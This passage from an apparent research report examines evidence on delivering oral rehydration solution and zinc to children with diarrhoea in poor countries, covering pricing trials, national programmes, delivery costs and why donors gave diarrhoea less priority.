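Free home delivery and home sales involved the same planned visit and advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of price. After adjusting for differences between the families, use was 12 percentage points higher when ORS was free (plausible range 6 to 18). Free home delivery and the voucher cost families the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of convenience. Adjusted use was 2 points higher with home delivery, but the plausible range ran from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, so there may be no real difference.

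Asking workers to go door to door advising and selling ORS raised use by 8 points compared with the control group, less than half the gain from giving ORS away.

Some families probably could not or would not pay 15 cents, but the price also discouraged health workers from offering the treatment. Workers in the home-sales group kept all the money from their sales, yet only 19% of households in that group reported an offer. The workers told researchers that they found sales visits unpleasant and avoided homes where they expected a refusal. Those who had free supplies to give away enjoyed the visits, which raised their standing in the village. The trial cannot separate the price's effect on workers from its effect on families.

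The finding on convenience applies only to places like these villages. The walk to the worker's home took about ten minutes on average, and the interviewers visited the 80 households closest to it. Many families with vouchers also collected their packets before anyone was ill. A third of the children with diarrhoea in the voucher group had ORS in the house when the illness began, compared with fewer than a tenth in the control group. Some voucher households got a free delivery by mistake. The voucher and delivery groups therefore had quite similar experiences. A family two hours from the nearest packet might behave very differently.

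Having ORS at home seemed to speed up treatment. With free home delivery, 39% of sick children got ORS on the first day, compared with about 20% in both the home-sales and control groups. Fewer families looked for treatment outside the home (53%, against 66% in the control group), and fewer children got antibiotics. This connects the two experiments, because a parent who already has ORS does not depend on what a pharmacist thinks parents want.

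The 77% is based on what caretakers reported, and people who have just received a gift may want to say they used it. To check, the researchers paid families in the free-delivery group a small sum to keep the packaging, whether or not they had used the contents. Of the households that reported using ORS, 92% had fewer packets left than they had received, which fits their answers but does not prove that the child drank it. ORS use was also unusually high in these villages before the trial, at about 60% of children with diarrhoea compared with 46% in Uganda as a whole, and free delivery made the most difference where use had been lowest.

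GiveWell relies on this one trial to predict what free ORS would do elsewhere. The voucher reduced the share of children who went without ORS by 40%. GiveWell lowers this to 27%, partly because the answers were self-reported and partly because other programmes may not create as much demand. In Nigeria, that would raise use from about 42% to 58%.

Four weeks is also a short time. Families may use up the packets, lose them or give them to older relatives, and nobody knows whether they would then buy more. A larger trial in Bauchi is meant to find out, and researchers there assigned half of the state's 323 wards to free home delivery and planned to survey families for 12 months. The original plan was only three months, which would not have shown whether use drops off later, according to GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative* (2023). The main outcome is again what caregivers report, according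 to Bonds's *The impact of pre-emptive home delivery of ORS + zinc* (2024). IPA expected results in 2026.

### Small prices and small rewards

Demand for other health products responds much more strongly to price. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, Cohen and Dupas (2008) randomly assigned the price that each prenatal clinic in their Kenyan study charged pregnant women for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. When the price rose from zero to $0.75, the share of women who took a net fell by 75%, even though $0.75 was only an eighth of the full cost.

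Kremer and Miguel, in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, found much the same with deworming drugs, also in Kenya. A small charge reduced the number of people who took them by 80%. By comparison, ORS use in Uganda was only about a sixth lower when it was sold at people's homes than when it was delivered free.

Timing likely explains part of the difference. A family pays for a bed net or a deworming pill today and may never notice the benefit, while a parent buying ORS has a child who is already sick. Ugandan families also had other ways to get ORS, whereas a woman who turned down a net at the clinic probably went without one.

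Rewards can lead more parents to vaccinate their children. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2010), in *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India*, studied 134 villages in Rajasthan, where vaccination was free. In the control villages, only 6% of young children had completed the basic course. The figure was 18% where the researchers arranged a reliable monthly vaccination camp, and 39% where the camp also gave parents a kilogram of lentils at each visit and a set of metal plates when the child completed the course.

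A bag of lentils is worth very little compared with protection from measles. It is unlikely to have persuaded parents who thought vaccines were dangerous, so most of those who responded had probably been putting the visit off. Even with reliable supply and this small reward, most children did not complete the course.

These experiments matter for forecasts that AI will make medicines or advice extremely cheap. Cutting a high price to a low one may reach fewer poor people than cutting the low price to zero, and somebody has to cover the remaining cost. Even when something is free, people may put off doing it if the benefit comes much later.

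### Does charging screen out people who would not use the product?

Many aid organisations used to charge a small price because they thought that people who pay for something presumably want it, whereas free nets and medicine might go unused or be thrown away. On this view, the fall in uptake is partly good, because the people who drop out would have wasted the product.

Cohen and Dupas designed their experiment to test this. They visited some of the women at home and found that those who had got their nets free were no less likely to be using them than those who had paid. They also measured haemoglobin in the women's blood to detect anaemia, a sign of greater need for protection from malaria. The women who paid did not appear to need the nets more.

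Charging is also hard to justify because fewer women get nets. If 100 women would take a free net and 25 would buy one at $0.75, charging would protect more women only if fewer than 25 of the free nets were used, even if every buyer slept under hers. Charging saves money on unused nets, but Cohen and Dupas estimate that free nets could save many more lives and would probably cost less per life saved, because widespread use also protects neighbours.

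The objection has better support for some other products. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water disinfectant door to door in Zambia and found that higher prices screened out households that would have used it less (*Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, 2010). Whether charging reduces waste should therefore be tested for each product.

For ORS, the evidence favours giving it away. *Evaluating India's Intensified Diarrhea Control Fortnight* cites the Uganda trial as showing that about 90% of caregivers who received free ORS gave it to a child who fell ill within the next month. That is again self-reported use over a short period, but charging for ORS could do little to raise so high a share. A wasted packet also costs only about 15 cents, while a child who needs one and doesn't have it may die.

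A more serious worry is that free packets could drive out the shops that sell ORS, leaving families worse off if the free supply stopped. Wagner and colleagues note that free distribution of other health products has not had this effect, but their trial was too short to test whether free ORS would.

### What people did not know

Teaching people about the treatment has a poor record. The plan for the India trial cites several studies that tried and failed to increase ORS use by educating providers. In Kenya, Kremer and Miguel found that health education did not change behaviour that spreads worms. They also found that people were less likely to take deworming drugs if their friends, or friends of friends, had been exposed to the programme. Word of mouth reduced demand for the drugs, although many forecasts assume it will spread useful products. This may be partly because most of the benefit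 of deworming goes to other people, who are less likely to catch worms from someone who has taken the drug.

But families and providers did lack some useful facts, which lessons about dehydration would not have supplied. In the Ugandan villages, about 95% of caretakers had heard of ORS before the trial, but only about 30% knew they could get it free in their own village. In India, providers knew what ORS was for but did not know that parents wanted it.

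An AI system that gave the standard advice on diarrhoea would tell most of the Indian providers something they already knew. The trial suggests that a system that persuaded parents to ask for ORS by name might help more, although 45% of the providers did not supply it even when asked.

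## What does it take to deliver a cheap treatment to every household?

Poverty alone does not explain low coverage of oral rehydration solution (ORS), since some very poor countries have done far better than others. *Scaling up access to oral rehydration solution for diarrhea* (Wilson, Morris and colleagues, 2013) compared survey data from 96 countries. In 20 of them, fewer than a quarter of children with diarrhoea got ORS, but at least two-thirds did in eight others, including Bangladesh, Malawi and Sierra Leone.

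### Bangladesh

Bangladesh's government started handing out ORS packets in 1981. According to *Bangladesh*, a history of the country's diarrhoea programmes, this had limited success in rural areas because no company made packets commercially. During the 1980s the charity BRAC taught 12 million women, about half the country's total, to make a substitute at home from sugar and salt. This spread the idea of rehydration, but doubts about the home-made drink's safety led to a return to packets. Non-profit groups sold these under a brand name, spent about $1 million a year on marketing and eventually supplied 220,000 shops. A packet cost about six cents in a shop and nothing in a public clinic.

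By 2011, 78% of Bangladeshi children with diarrhoea got ORS. Wilson and colleagues had expected a ceiling of about 75%, because roughly a quarter of bouts are too short or mild for parents to seek treatment.

Since most families already used ORS, the next campaign could concentrate on zinc. *Sustainability of zinc coverage for acute childhood diarrhea in Bangladesh* (Beam, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a research centre in Dhaka spent nearly three years preparing. Its staff asked parents why they would give a child zinc and how much they would pay. When they learned that health workers worried about giving zinc to malnourished children, they ran safety studies. One followed more than 25,000 children in hospital and found no serious side effects.

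The health ministry insisted on a local product. The French patent holder shared its technology, which led to Baby Zinc, a vanilla-flavoured tablet that dissolves in water. The government let shops sell it without a prescription. The campaign advertised it with a jingle and a television drama, and trained the unlicensed "village doctors" whom families consulted first in more than 70% of cases.

Zinc use rose from 25% of cases in 2007, soon after the launch, to 51% in 2022. The project ended in 2008, so people kept taking up zinc for years without it. The gap in use between the richest and poorest fifths of households fell from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

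The 2022 survey included only about 60 to 100 sick children in each wealth group, so the true gap could be about 15 points in either direction. The surveys also do not record whether a child finished the tablets. Three surveys between 2011 and 2014 put the share of children who got both ORS and zinc at 33%, then 11%, then 36%. Treatment is unlikely to have fallen and recovered so quickly, so the surveys probably measured it differently.

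### Zinc in other countries

Other countries have since run large zinc programmes. The table combines results from Beam and colleagues with figures for Uganda from *A retrospective mixed-methods evaluation of a national ORS and zinc scale-up program* (Lam, Kirchhoffer and colleagues, 2019) and for Zambia from *More than half of under-5 deaths could be prevented* (Berry, 2025). The Ugandan and Zambian figures count only children who got both ORS and zinc.

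| Country | Scale of programme | Early coverage | Latest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | National | 25% (2007) | 51% (2022) |
| Kenya | National | 0.2% (2008) | 39.5% (2022) |
| Zambia | Pilot, then national | Under 1% (2012) | 38% (2024) |
| Uganda | National | 1% (2011) | 30% (2016) |
| Nepal | 30 of 75 districts | 0.4% (2006) | 17.9% (2022) |

The programmes in Kenya and Uganda were part of a larger effort by the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a non-profit that works with governments to get medicines to more people. The effort also covered three states in India and eight in Nigeria. *Increasing coverage of pediatric diarrhea treatment in high-burden countries* (Schroder, Battu and colleagues, 2019) explains that CHAI wanted to break a "market trap". Few families asked for ORS and zinc, so manufacturers did not invest in them, and the products stayed scarce and expensive.

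CHAI helped local companies register and sell new products, sent promoters to shops and clinics, paid for advertising and persuaded governments to allow the sale of zinc without a prescription. It did not give away any medicine. Between 2012 and 2016 the average price of a full treatment fell from $1.50 to $0.87. The share of private shops and clinics with both ORS and zinc in stock rose from 28% to 66%. Average ORS coverage across the four programmes rose from 35% to 48%, and coverage with both ORS and zinc rose from 1% to 24%.

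In Uganda, though, ORS coverage was 44% before the programme and 47% after it, a difference that could be due to chance. The national medical store had switched from sending public clinics single packets of ORS to sending packs that combined it with zinc, so many patients who would have got ORS anyway now got zinc too. If GiveWell is right to assume that zinc saves no extra lives, Uganda's jump from 1% to 30% prevented few deaths. Kenya's ORS coverage also rose by only about three points, while coverage in the Nigerian states rose from 38% to 55%.

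### Keeping clinics supplied

Sierra Leone and Senegal show how much supply matters. Senegal is stable and has fairly good infrastructure, while Sierra Leone had a civil war from 1991 to 2002. Yet ORS coverage was 73% in Sierra Leone in 2010 and had never reached 25% in Senegal.

After the war, Sierra Leone's health ministry tracked its stocks of ORS closely, local districts placed their own orders, and supervisors refilled community health workers' kits. In Senegal, Wilson and colleagues report, essential drugs were easiest to find in the central stores and scarcer closer to patients. Private shops could not sell ORS as a medicine because it lacked the necessary registration. Senegal had 1,600 village "health huts", but they charged families the full cost of medicines.

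ORS coverage can also fall when supply weakens. Tanzania's coverage reached 58% in 1992 and later fell by 14 percentage points. By 2009, only 57% of public health facilities had ORS, and one of the country's two manufacturers had gone bankrupt. Neighbouring Malawi kept its coverage high with free packets in public clinics, subsidised packets in shops and community health workers in remote areas.

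Sierra Leone made health care free for young children and for pregnant and breastfeeding women in 2010. The policy came too late to explain the country's high ORS coverage, which had passed 50% by 2003, but it may have helped the poorest. *Trends and inequalities in oral rehydration therapy and continued feeding for children* (Osborne and Bangura, 2024) reports the share of children with diarrhea who were given fluids and kept eating. Between 2008 and 2019, that share rose from 47% to 58% in the poorest fifth of households and fell from 60% to 56% in the richest. But the samples were small, and the national figure rose by only three points.

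Zambia's programme concentrated on the product. In 2010, ColaLife, a small British charity, started work on a pack that contains both ORS and zinc. According to *Institutionalizing Innovation*, the government adopted the pack in 2018 and private companies took over ownership. Berry, who co-founded ColaLife, recommends asking parents what problems they have treating diarrhoea at home. He expects them to say that one-litre packets are too big, that ORS tastes bad and that they rarely get zinc. He also thinks health workers are more willing to teach parents about diarrhoea when they have a good product to point to.

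A combined pack is not essential, however. Bangladesh kept the two products separate because a child should stop taking ORS when the diarrhoea ends but continue taking zinc for ten days. Combined packs can also cost more than the separate products at first, as they did in Uganda, where the government ordered them before cheap ones were on the market.

### What the successful programmes had in common

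Bangladesh, Kenya and Uganda had the highest zinc coverage in Beam and colleagues' comparison. All three had national programmes, worked with local manufacturers, made zinc available without a prescription, and trained the private sellers that many families use, including unlicensed ones in Bangladesh. These steps are sensible, but it is hard to know which mattered. Ghana and Nigeria also worked to make zinc available without a prescription, and their coverage was lower.

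Wilson and colleagues tried to be more systematic by scoring nine countries out of 14 for their efforts to promote ORS. All four countries they counted as lasting successes got full marks for marketing, and none of the others did. But Trinidad and Tobago scored 11 overall, more than Sierra Leone, and its coverage still fell, probably because diarrhoea was no longer a major danger there. The researchers also knew which countries had succeeded when they scored them.

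A more basic problem with before-and-after comparisons is that coverage might have risen anyway, since WHO and UNICEF were recommending zinc everywhere and new products were reaching many markets. Schroder and colleagues therefore compared the CHAI programmes with nearby countries. Coverage with both treatments rose by 2.6 points a year in Kenya, barely faster than the 2.2 points for Sub-Saharan Africa as a whole. In Uganda and the Nigerian states it rose by about 7 points a year, which is much better evidence that something in those places raised coverage.

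Even there, the programme may not have been the only cause. CHAI chose areas where the government was already keen, and such governments might have made progress without it. In India, the "before" survey dates from 2007–08, some four years before the programme began, so part of the rise in ORS use from 22% to 48% could have happened before the programme started. In Kenya, most of the increase in zinc use came after 2016, when the programme had ended. That increase could be a delayed success, like Bangladesh's, or it could have had another cause.

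Many of the evaluators also had a stake in the results. Two of Beam's co-authors had worked on the Bangladesh campaign, and CHAI staff led the evaluations of CHAI's programmes. The evaluations relied partly on independent household surveys, which limits how much bias could affect the coverage figures, but bias could still affect how the evaluators explained those figures.

The country programmes are good evidence that coverage can rise quickly in poor countries, but much weaker evidence about how much any one measure contributes or what it would achieve elsewhere.

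### Free delivery in Bauchi

With funding from GiveWell, CHAI now runs the free home deliveries being tested in the Bauchi trial. Bauchi was one of the Nigerian states in CHAI's earlier programme. CHAI pays local people, mostly women, to find every home with a child under five, explain the treatment and leave two combined packs per child, enough for two bouts of diarrhoea.

GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative — Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution* estimates the benefit as follows:

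1. Bauchi has about 1.51 million children under five.
2. Free delivery raises the share who get ORS when they have diarrhoea from 46% to 63%. Those 17 points are about 257,000 children.
3. Without ORS, 1.3% of these children would die within a year from causes related to diarrhoea, or about 3,340.
4. ORS prevents 60% of those deaths, or about 2,000.

The delivery budget is $4.15 million, so each death averted costs about $2,079.

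GiveWell considers this a bargain, but several of the inputs could be too optimistic. If ORS use rose from 46% to 63%, the share of children who go without it would fall by 31%. When GiveWell made the grant, it estimated only a 37% chance that the reduction would be at least 30%. If the reduction were 20%, each death averted would cost about $3,300.

The death rate is uncertain too. GiveWell's figures imply that about 14,000 young children in Bauchi die each year of causes related to diarrhoea. That is about 15% of the 98,000 diarrhoea deaths that one estimate gives for all of Nigeria, although Bauchi has only 4% of the country's young children. Part of the difference is reasonable, because GiveWell includes deaths to which diarrhoea contributed indirectly, and IPA reports that diarrhoea is more than twice as common in Bauchi as in Nigeria overall. Still, GiveWell thought it more likely than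 not that the trial would find less diarrhoea than its own model assumes.

The calculation is also based on a full year of extra ORS use from a single delivery. Two packs may not last that long where children have several bouts of diarrhea a year. If the benefit lasted six months, the cost per death averted would double to about $4,200.

The randomised trial in Bauchi should settle some of this. According to Bonds, it can reliably detect an increase in ORS use as small as 7.3 points over the full year, well below the 17 points GiveWell expects. For a single month, it can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, so it may not show exactly when the packs run out. It is also too small to measure the effect on deaths.

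The researchers have not yet published results. The campaign started about eight months late because listing the households and buying the packs took longer than planned. Bonds's trial record, updated in May 2026, gives April 2027 as the completion date.

### What if the packs cost nothing?

The products account for less than a third of the delivery budget:

| Item | Cost | Share | Cost per child |
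|---|---|---|---|
| ORS and zinc | $1.29 million | 31% | $0.86 |
| CHAI's technical help and coordination | $1.96 million | 47% | $1.29 |
| Running the campaign, including recruitment and training | $0.53 million | 13% | $0.35 |
| CHAI's overheads | $0.37 million | 9% | $0.25 |

If a new technology made ORS and zinc free to produce and transport, the rest of the campaign would cost $2.85 million, which is most of the current total. The cost per death averted would fall from $2,079 to about $1,430, so the same money could reach 45% more children. Halving the price of the products would save only 16%.

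The trial makes delivery look somewhat more expensive than it would normally be, because CHAI has to run a separate campaign in each half of the state and hire and train people twice. GiveWell's estimate for an ordinary statewide campaign suggests that the products would account for nearly 40% of the cost. But the trial's original budget leaves out about $550,000 that GiveWell has since given CHAI for the longer timetable and cost overruns, which is more than 40% of what the ORS and zinc cost.

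The same arithmetic applies to other goods. Suppose a new medicine cost $20 per child and delivery cost $1.89, as in Bauchi. Making the medicine as cheap as ORS and zinc would cut the total cost from about $22 to under $3. Making it free would then save only another 86 cents. Technology that makes goods cheaper, including AI, can therefore help a great deal with medicines that are still expensive, but much less with those that are already cheap, which include many of the treatments that poor children lack today.

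Families may not receive the whole saving either. In Uganda, new brands of zinc had wholesale prices 59% to 82% below those of older brands, but the average price across brands in 2016 was $0.82, about 42% below the $1.41 that the leading brand sold for in 2011. The government recommended a price of $0.58 for a full course of ORS and zinc, but in 2016 shops still charged a total of $1.21 for the two products sold separately.

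### Sharing the cost of a visit

Another way to save money is to add ORS to a visit that someone is already making. New Incentives, a charity that pays families in northern Nigeria small sums to have their babies vaccinated, has started giving out ORS at those clinic visits. It estimates that this costs about $1 extra per child, since its vaccination programme already pays for the staff and record-keeping. Staff count ORS packets every week and keep at least two weeks' supply in reserve, which should prevent most stock-outs.

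This approach reaches only babies whose parents bring them to be vaccinated, so it misses older children and probably many of the most isolated families. Adults in the area also drink ORS for energy, and nobody yet knows how many of the packets go to them. In *New Incentives — Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution* (2024), GiveWell predicted that adding ORS and zinc to the visits would raise use by 12 to 16 percentage points. New Incentives later dropped zinc, which made up about a third of the cost of a combined pack, and GiveWell decided not to make the grant.

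A pilot in Chad tested whether health workers who already deliver malaria medicine door to door can also deliver oral rehydration solution and zinc. It was designed to reach 13,000 children, according to Malaria Consortium's *Integrated delivery of oral rehydration solution and zinc with seasonal malaria chemoprevention*. Its planners expected the extra task to add a few minutes to each visit, so a team would reach about 70 households a day instead of 75.

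When the visits are already paid for, the price of the product matters much more. GiveWell's *Clear Solutions — Evaluation of Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution Pilot* (2025) reports that suppliers first quoted more than $0.80 for a combined pack in Chad, compared with less than $0.40 in Nigeria. Chad is landlocked and has no domestic manufacturer. The organisers eventually paid about $0.50, and at a larger scale they hope to share almost every cost except the packs. Cheaper production would help a programme like this far more than the one in Bauchi, but only where someone already pays health workers to visit every home.

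## Who makes a cheap treatment a priority, and who pays for it?

Large health programmes start only when a government, charity or donor decides that a disease is important enough to spend money on. In the 1980s many of them decided this about diarrhoea, and use of oral rehydration rose faster than it has since.

### The campaign years

Until the late 1970s, the usual medical advice for diarrhoea was to take drugs to stop it and to avoid food and drink for a day or two. Many experts thought the real solution was clean water and sanitation, which most poor countries would not have for a long time. In 1978, WHO instead set up a diarrhoea programme that concentrated on preventing deaths by treating children who were already ill (Wolfheim, Fontaine and Merson, 2019, *Evolution of the World Health Organization’s programmatic actions to control diarrheal diseases*).

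The programme paid for research and helped governments use the results. It encouraged each country to appoint a manager, write a plan and give diarrhoea its own line in the health budget. By the end of 1995 more than 570,000 health workers had taken its courses, an estimated 38% of those who regularly treated children with diarrhoea. About 80 countries had working national programmes. By 1996 WHO and its partners had used 425 household surveys to check progress.

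In 1982, UNICEF launched a child survival campaign with four parts: growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. Its director, James Grant, carried a packet of oral rehydration salts in his pocket and would show it to anyone. Cash and Potter (2014), in *Effectiveness of international aid for diarrheal disease control and potential for future*, explain that aid agencies liked these measures because they had clear targets and results that were easy to report. (Cash is one of the two researchers who tested the treatment in Dhaka in 1968.) Oral rehydration and immunisation became known as the "twin engines" of child survival.

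Much of the money came from USAID, the US government's aid agency. By 1981 it was supporting 67 diarrhoea projects in 30 countries. It later paid most of the cost of three international conferences on oral rehydration, and it funded Egypt's national programme for ten years.

### How diarrhoea lost its own programme

In 1990 WHO merged the diarrhoea programme with its programme for pneumonia and other respiratory infections. It added child health and development to the new department's work in 1996, adolescents in 1998, and mothers and newborns in 2010. Funding had grown until 1992 but then levelled off, even as the department's duties grew.

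WHO had good reasons for these changes. As deaths from diarrhoea fell, pneumonia accounted for a larger share of the remaining deaths. Sick children also often have signs of several illnesses, and a health worker trained only in diarrhoea may miss malaria. In 1997 WHO and UNICEF therefore launched the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, which taught health workers to assess the whole child.

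But WHO saw this broader approach as a strategy for countries to adopt and, unlike with diarrhoea, deliberately did not support national programmes to carry it out. Most of its support for diarrhoea programmes ended abruptly. Cash and Potter report that many governments struggled to afford the broader approach and that many successful diarrhoea programmes in effect closed. They also mention changes of leadership and the loss of key staff.

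Wolfheim and colleagues argue that the change left nobody accountable for results and replaced precise targets and regular checks with a culture of "waving the flag" for child health. Two of the three are retired from WHO and UNICEF and may be fond of the old programme. A 2016 review by the two agencies associated the integrated approach with a 15% reduction in child mortality where countries used it in both clinics and communities. But the review also called for much greater accountability from WHO and UNICEF, which lends the complaint some support.

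The loss of the programme cannot fully explain why use of ORS stopped rising. About 32% of children with diarrhoea got ORS or a recommended home-made fluid in 1988, and WHO's estimate for oral rehydration in 1995 was 34%. Use had nearly stopped growing while funding was still increasing. The comparison is rough because WHO changed its definition of oral rehydration twice between 1981 and 1993, first adding home-made fluids and later requiring that the child also keep eating. But it still suggests that the programme had run into barriers, perhaps including health workers' beliefs, before it lost its funding.

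Between 1992 and 2005, use of oral rehydration fell by more than 10% in several countries. Losing the programme may help explain this, since Cash and Potter think the weaker focus on diarrhoea probably contributed.

The history of zinc also fits the idea that a new treatment spreads faster when someone is responsible for spreading it. WHO and UNICEF recommended zinc in 2004, after most national diarrhoea programmes had ended. *Developing a Scorecard to Assess Global Progress in Scaling Up Diarrhea Control* (Rosinski, Narine and Yamey, 2013) reported that fewer than 1% of children with diarrhoea in developing countries were getting it. By comparison, use of oral rehydration had reached about 30% ten years after WHO set up its diarrhoea programme. Zinc was harder to promote, since it helps the child less and many countries required a prescription. But Bangladesh, which ran its own national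 zinc campaign, did far better than 1%.

### How far diarrhoea fell down the agenda

Bump, Reich and Johnson (2013), in *Diarrhoeal diseases and the global health agenda*, tried to measure how far diarrhoea had fallen as a priority. They used four indicators: how many children got treatment, how important people thought the problem was, how much money and institutional support it received, and how much researchers published about it. They concluded that its priority was between a sixth and a third of what it had been in 1985.

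Some of that decline was reasonable, because deaths had fallen too. The estimates by Black and colleagues imply that diarrhoea killed roughly 2.3 million young children in 1985, and WHO and UNICEF put the figure for 2010 at 751,000. Deaths had also fallen to about a third of their 1985 level, so priority fell at least as far as deaths and perhaps twice as far.

However, the need for ORS does not shrink as deaths fall. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once the disease was gone, but ORS keeps children alive without preventing diarrhoea, and children still have almost 1.7 billion bouts a year. If governments and donors judge a disease by its deaths, an effective treatment can lose support while as many children as ever depend on it.

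This seems to have happened with diarrhoea. PATH, a health non-profit, commissioned the consultancy FSG to study why the disease got so little attention. For *Diarrheal Disease Advocacy* (2008), FSG asked 33 donors, officials, campaigners and researchers how much priority the global health community gave to eight health problems. On average, they gave AIDS 32 points out of 100, malaria 18 and tuberculosis 14. Diarrhoea came last with 6, although it was the second leading cause of death among young children in developing countries.

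Several people told FSG that the success of the 1980s had left the impression that "the problem has been solved". They also felt the lack of a champion, and one said that "no one has filled the shoes of Jim Grant", who left UNICEF in 1995. Large charities campaigned for child survival in general, but none concentrated on diarrhoea.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. It records what a few people thought others cared about, and only a third of those invited replied. FSG had sought people with an interest in diarrhoea, who may be more likely to see it as neglected. Diarrhoea was also only one point behind malnutrition and newborn conditions. AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis, which together got 64 of the 100 points, were far ahead of everything else.

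Spending data show a similar gap. Smith, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting patterns and competing explanations for infectious disease priority in global health*, found that HIV had received more aid since 2000 than any other infectious disease they studied. From 2000 to 2019, diarrhoea killed 1.4 times as many people as HIV. Smith and colleagues could not determine how much aid went to diarrhoea, because the main health aid database does not track it separately.

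Parashar, Nanda and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing priority received by global health issues*, used the closest category to diarrhoea they could find, which combined spending on newborn and child health. This spending rose from $776 million in 2000 to $2.2 billion in 2015, then fell to $1.3 billion in 2020. They warn that it is a poor substitute for a figure on diarrhoea. Cash and Potter had the same trouble with older records, because some donors never had a budget line for diarrhoea. Without a recorded amount, it is hard to criticise a donor for cutting it.

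It is also unclear who should act first. Many people told FSG that health ministers prioritize whatever donors will fund, while donors say they want to support ministers' priorities. A disease that neither side brings up can stay off the agenda for years, even if both would agree it matters.

### Why HIV was different

Organised pressure helped make HIV treatment a priority. In the late 1980s and 1990s, people with HIV in the United States and Europe protested, learned the science and pushed governments and drug companies to move faster. In South Africa, the Treatment Action Campaign took the government to court over access to medicine and won in 2002. Large funders soon followed. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria started in 2002, and the US government announced its AIDS programme, PEPFAR, in 2003.

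ORS should have been much easier to prioritise than HIV drugs because it was cheaper and simpler to use. Around 2000, a year of HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 at rich-country prices, and patients had to take them for life. But people with HIV were often adults who lived with the infection for years, which gave them time and a strong reason to organise. Some lived in rich countries and could put pressure on their own politicians. Diarrhoea mostly kills toddlers within days, and their parents are poor and live far from any donor country's capital. PATH suggests that diarrhoea is also something of a taboo subject.

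In 2010 the Global Fund spent $630 million on malaria treatment, according to Rosinski and colleagues. UNICEF, the largest buyer of the diarrhoea treatments ORS and zinc, spent $4.9 million on ORS and $2.3 million on zinc. These figures exaggerate the neglect of diarrhoea, since ORS is cheaper than malaria drugs and many countries make their own ORS.

It is less clear that HIV took money away from diarrhoea, which seems to have missed out on new money more than it lost existing money. Of the 19 people who answered FSG's question about why attention had faded, 18 mentioned the priority given to other diseases, and some described health funding as a zero-sum game. But WHO's money for diarrhoea and related work levelled off about ten years before the Global Fund existed. The total was not fixed either. Parashar and colleagues report that aid for malaria rose from $160 million in 2000 to about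 $2 billion in 2010, and aid for tuberculosis rose about tenfold.

Competition may be more direct within a single country, where the same few officials and clinics have to handle every disease. Inter Press Service (2009) reported that HIV received three-quarters of health aid in Rwanda, where infection rates were relatively low. Ross (2009) argued that aid should go where the burden of disease is greatest, but not at the expense of HIV or malaria. That is easier when budgets are growing.

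Publicity alone does not seem to be enough. Rosinski and colleagues cite a count of newspaper articles from 1981 to 2008 in which HIV, tuberculosis and malaria got nearly five times as much coverage as pneumonia, diarrhoea and measles. Yet Parashar and colleagues found that from 2000 to 2021 diarrhoea appeared in more news items than malaria or tuberculosis. Some of these items probably mentioned it only as a symptom of another illness, but the coverage did not bring diarrhoea a fund of its own.

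### What enough ORS and zinc would cost

UNICEF estimates that properly treating every bout of childhood diarrhoea would take about 4 billion packets of ORS and 20 billion zinc tablets a year. At the market prices in the Uganda trial, $0.15 for a packet and $0.30 for ten tablets, the ORS and the zinc would each cost about $600 million a year, or $1.2 billion in total.

Buying in bulk is cheaper. UNICEF's *Oral Rehydration Salts and Zinc* (2022) lists 2021 prices of $64.36 for 1,000 one-litre packets of oral rehydration salts and $1.33 for 100 zinc tablets. More recent UNICEF catalogue entries list 100 zinc tablets at $1.43, 100 flavoured packets at $7.01 (*ORS low osm. flavour 20.5g/1L CAR/100*) and 100 unflavoured packets at $12.30 (*ORS low osm. 20.5g/1L/ CAR-/100*).

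| Prices used | 4 billion packets of ORS | 20 billion zinc tablets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market prices in the Uganda trial | $600 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| UNICEF, 2021 | $257 million | $266 million | $523 million |
| UNICEF, recent, flavoured ORS | $280 million | $286 million | $566 million |
| UNICEF, recent, unflavoured ORS | $492 million | $286 million | $778 million |

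The recent ORS prices are for small cartons, so a buyer of billions of packets would probably pay less. But an order of that size could raise ingredient prices, at least at first.

These totals include children who already get treatment. If about 45% of bouts are treated with ORS and 22% with zinc, the missing supplies would cost about $350 million a year at UNICEF's 2021 prices. The missing ORS alone would cost about $140 million, and ORS probably provides most of the protection against death.

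Delivery would bring the total to about $1.7 billion a year if the products made up 31% of it, as they did in the Bauchi campaign. This estimate is crude because wages and distances vary, and many families could buy ORS at a shop. It also leaves out the cost of persuading health workers to offer ORS.

Even $1.7 billion is less than 0.002% of the world's output. The world economy has grown enormously since the 1980s, so treating diarrhoea has become easier to afford. If AI made the world several times richer, the sum would be an even smaller share of income, but the world can already afford it.

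### Why the money is hard to find

Market researchers cited by UNICEF valued worldwide ORS sales at around $650 million in 2021, more than twice what 4 billion packets would cost at UNICEF's prices. That figure presumably includes shop mark-ups, sales to adults and more expensive products in richer countries. The market supplies people who ask for ORS and can pay for it, but nobody has to make sure that it reaches children whose families don't ask or can't pay.

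Companies have little reason to look for these children. UNICEF describes ORS and zinc as products with low prices and low profit margins. This keeps them affordable but discourages companies from investing in quality, new versions or advertising. UNICEF's competitive tenders help keep prices low, which also makes the treatment less attractive to sell.

Zinc shows what happens when the market is weak. Updated WHO guidance suggests a daily dose of 5 mg, mainly because the usual 20 mg makes some children vomit. But no company sells 5 mg tablets yet, so WHO and UNICEF advise health workers to keep using the stronger ones.

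Donors could make up for weak demand by promising to buy large amounts over several years, but UNICEF says their funding is volatile and no global fund is dedicated to ORS and zinc. UNICEF buys about 50 million packets a year, little more than 1% of the estimated need, and its orders rise and fall with emergencies and country programme budgets. Manufacturers cannot plan around such unpredictable orders, so few expand.

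National governments could pay instead, but their budgets for ORS and zinc are also too small. Donated supplies can make it easier for governments to put off paying. Cash and Potter report that local organisations and manufacturers took over from UNICEF in Bangladesh, while Senegal and Madagascar found it hard to stop relying on UNICEF's packets. In Madagascar, a project to expand ORS use, funded largely by USAID and UNICEF, ran from 2008 to 2010. The government had never fully supported the project, which lost direction when the money ended.

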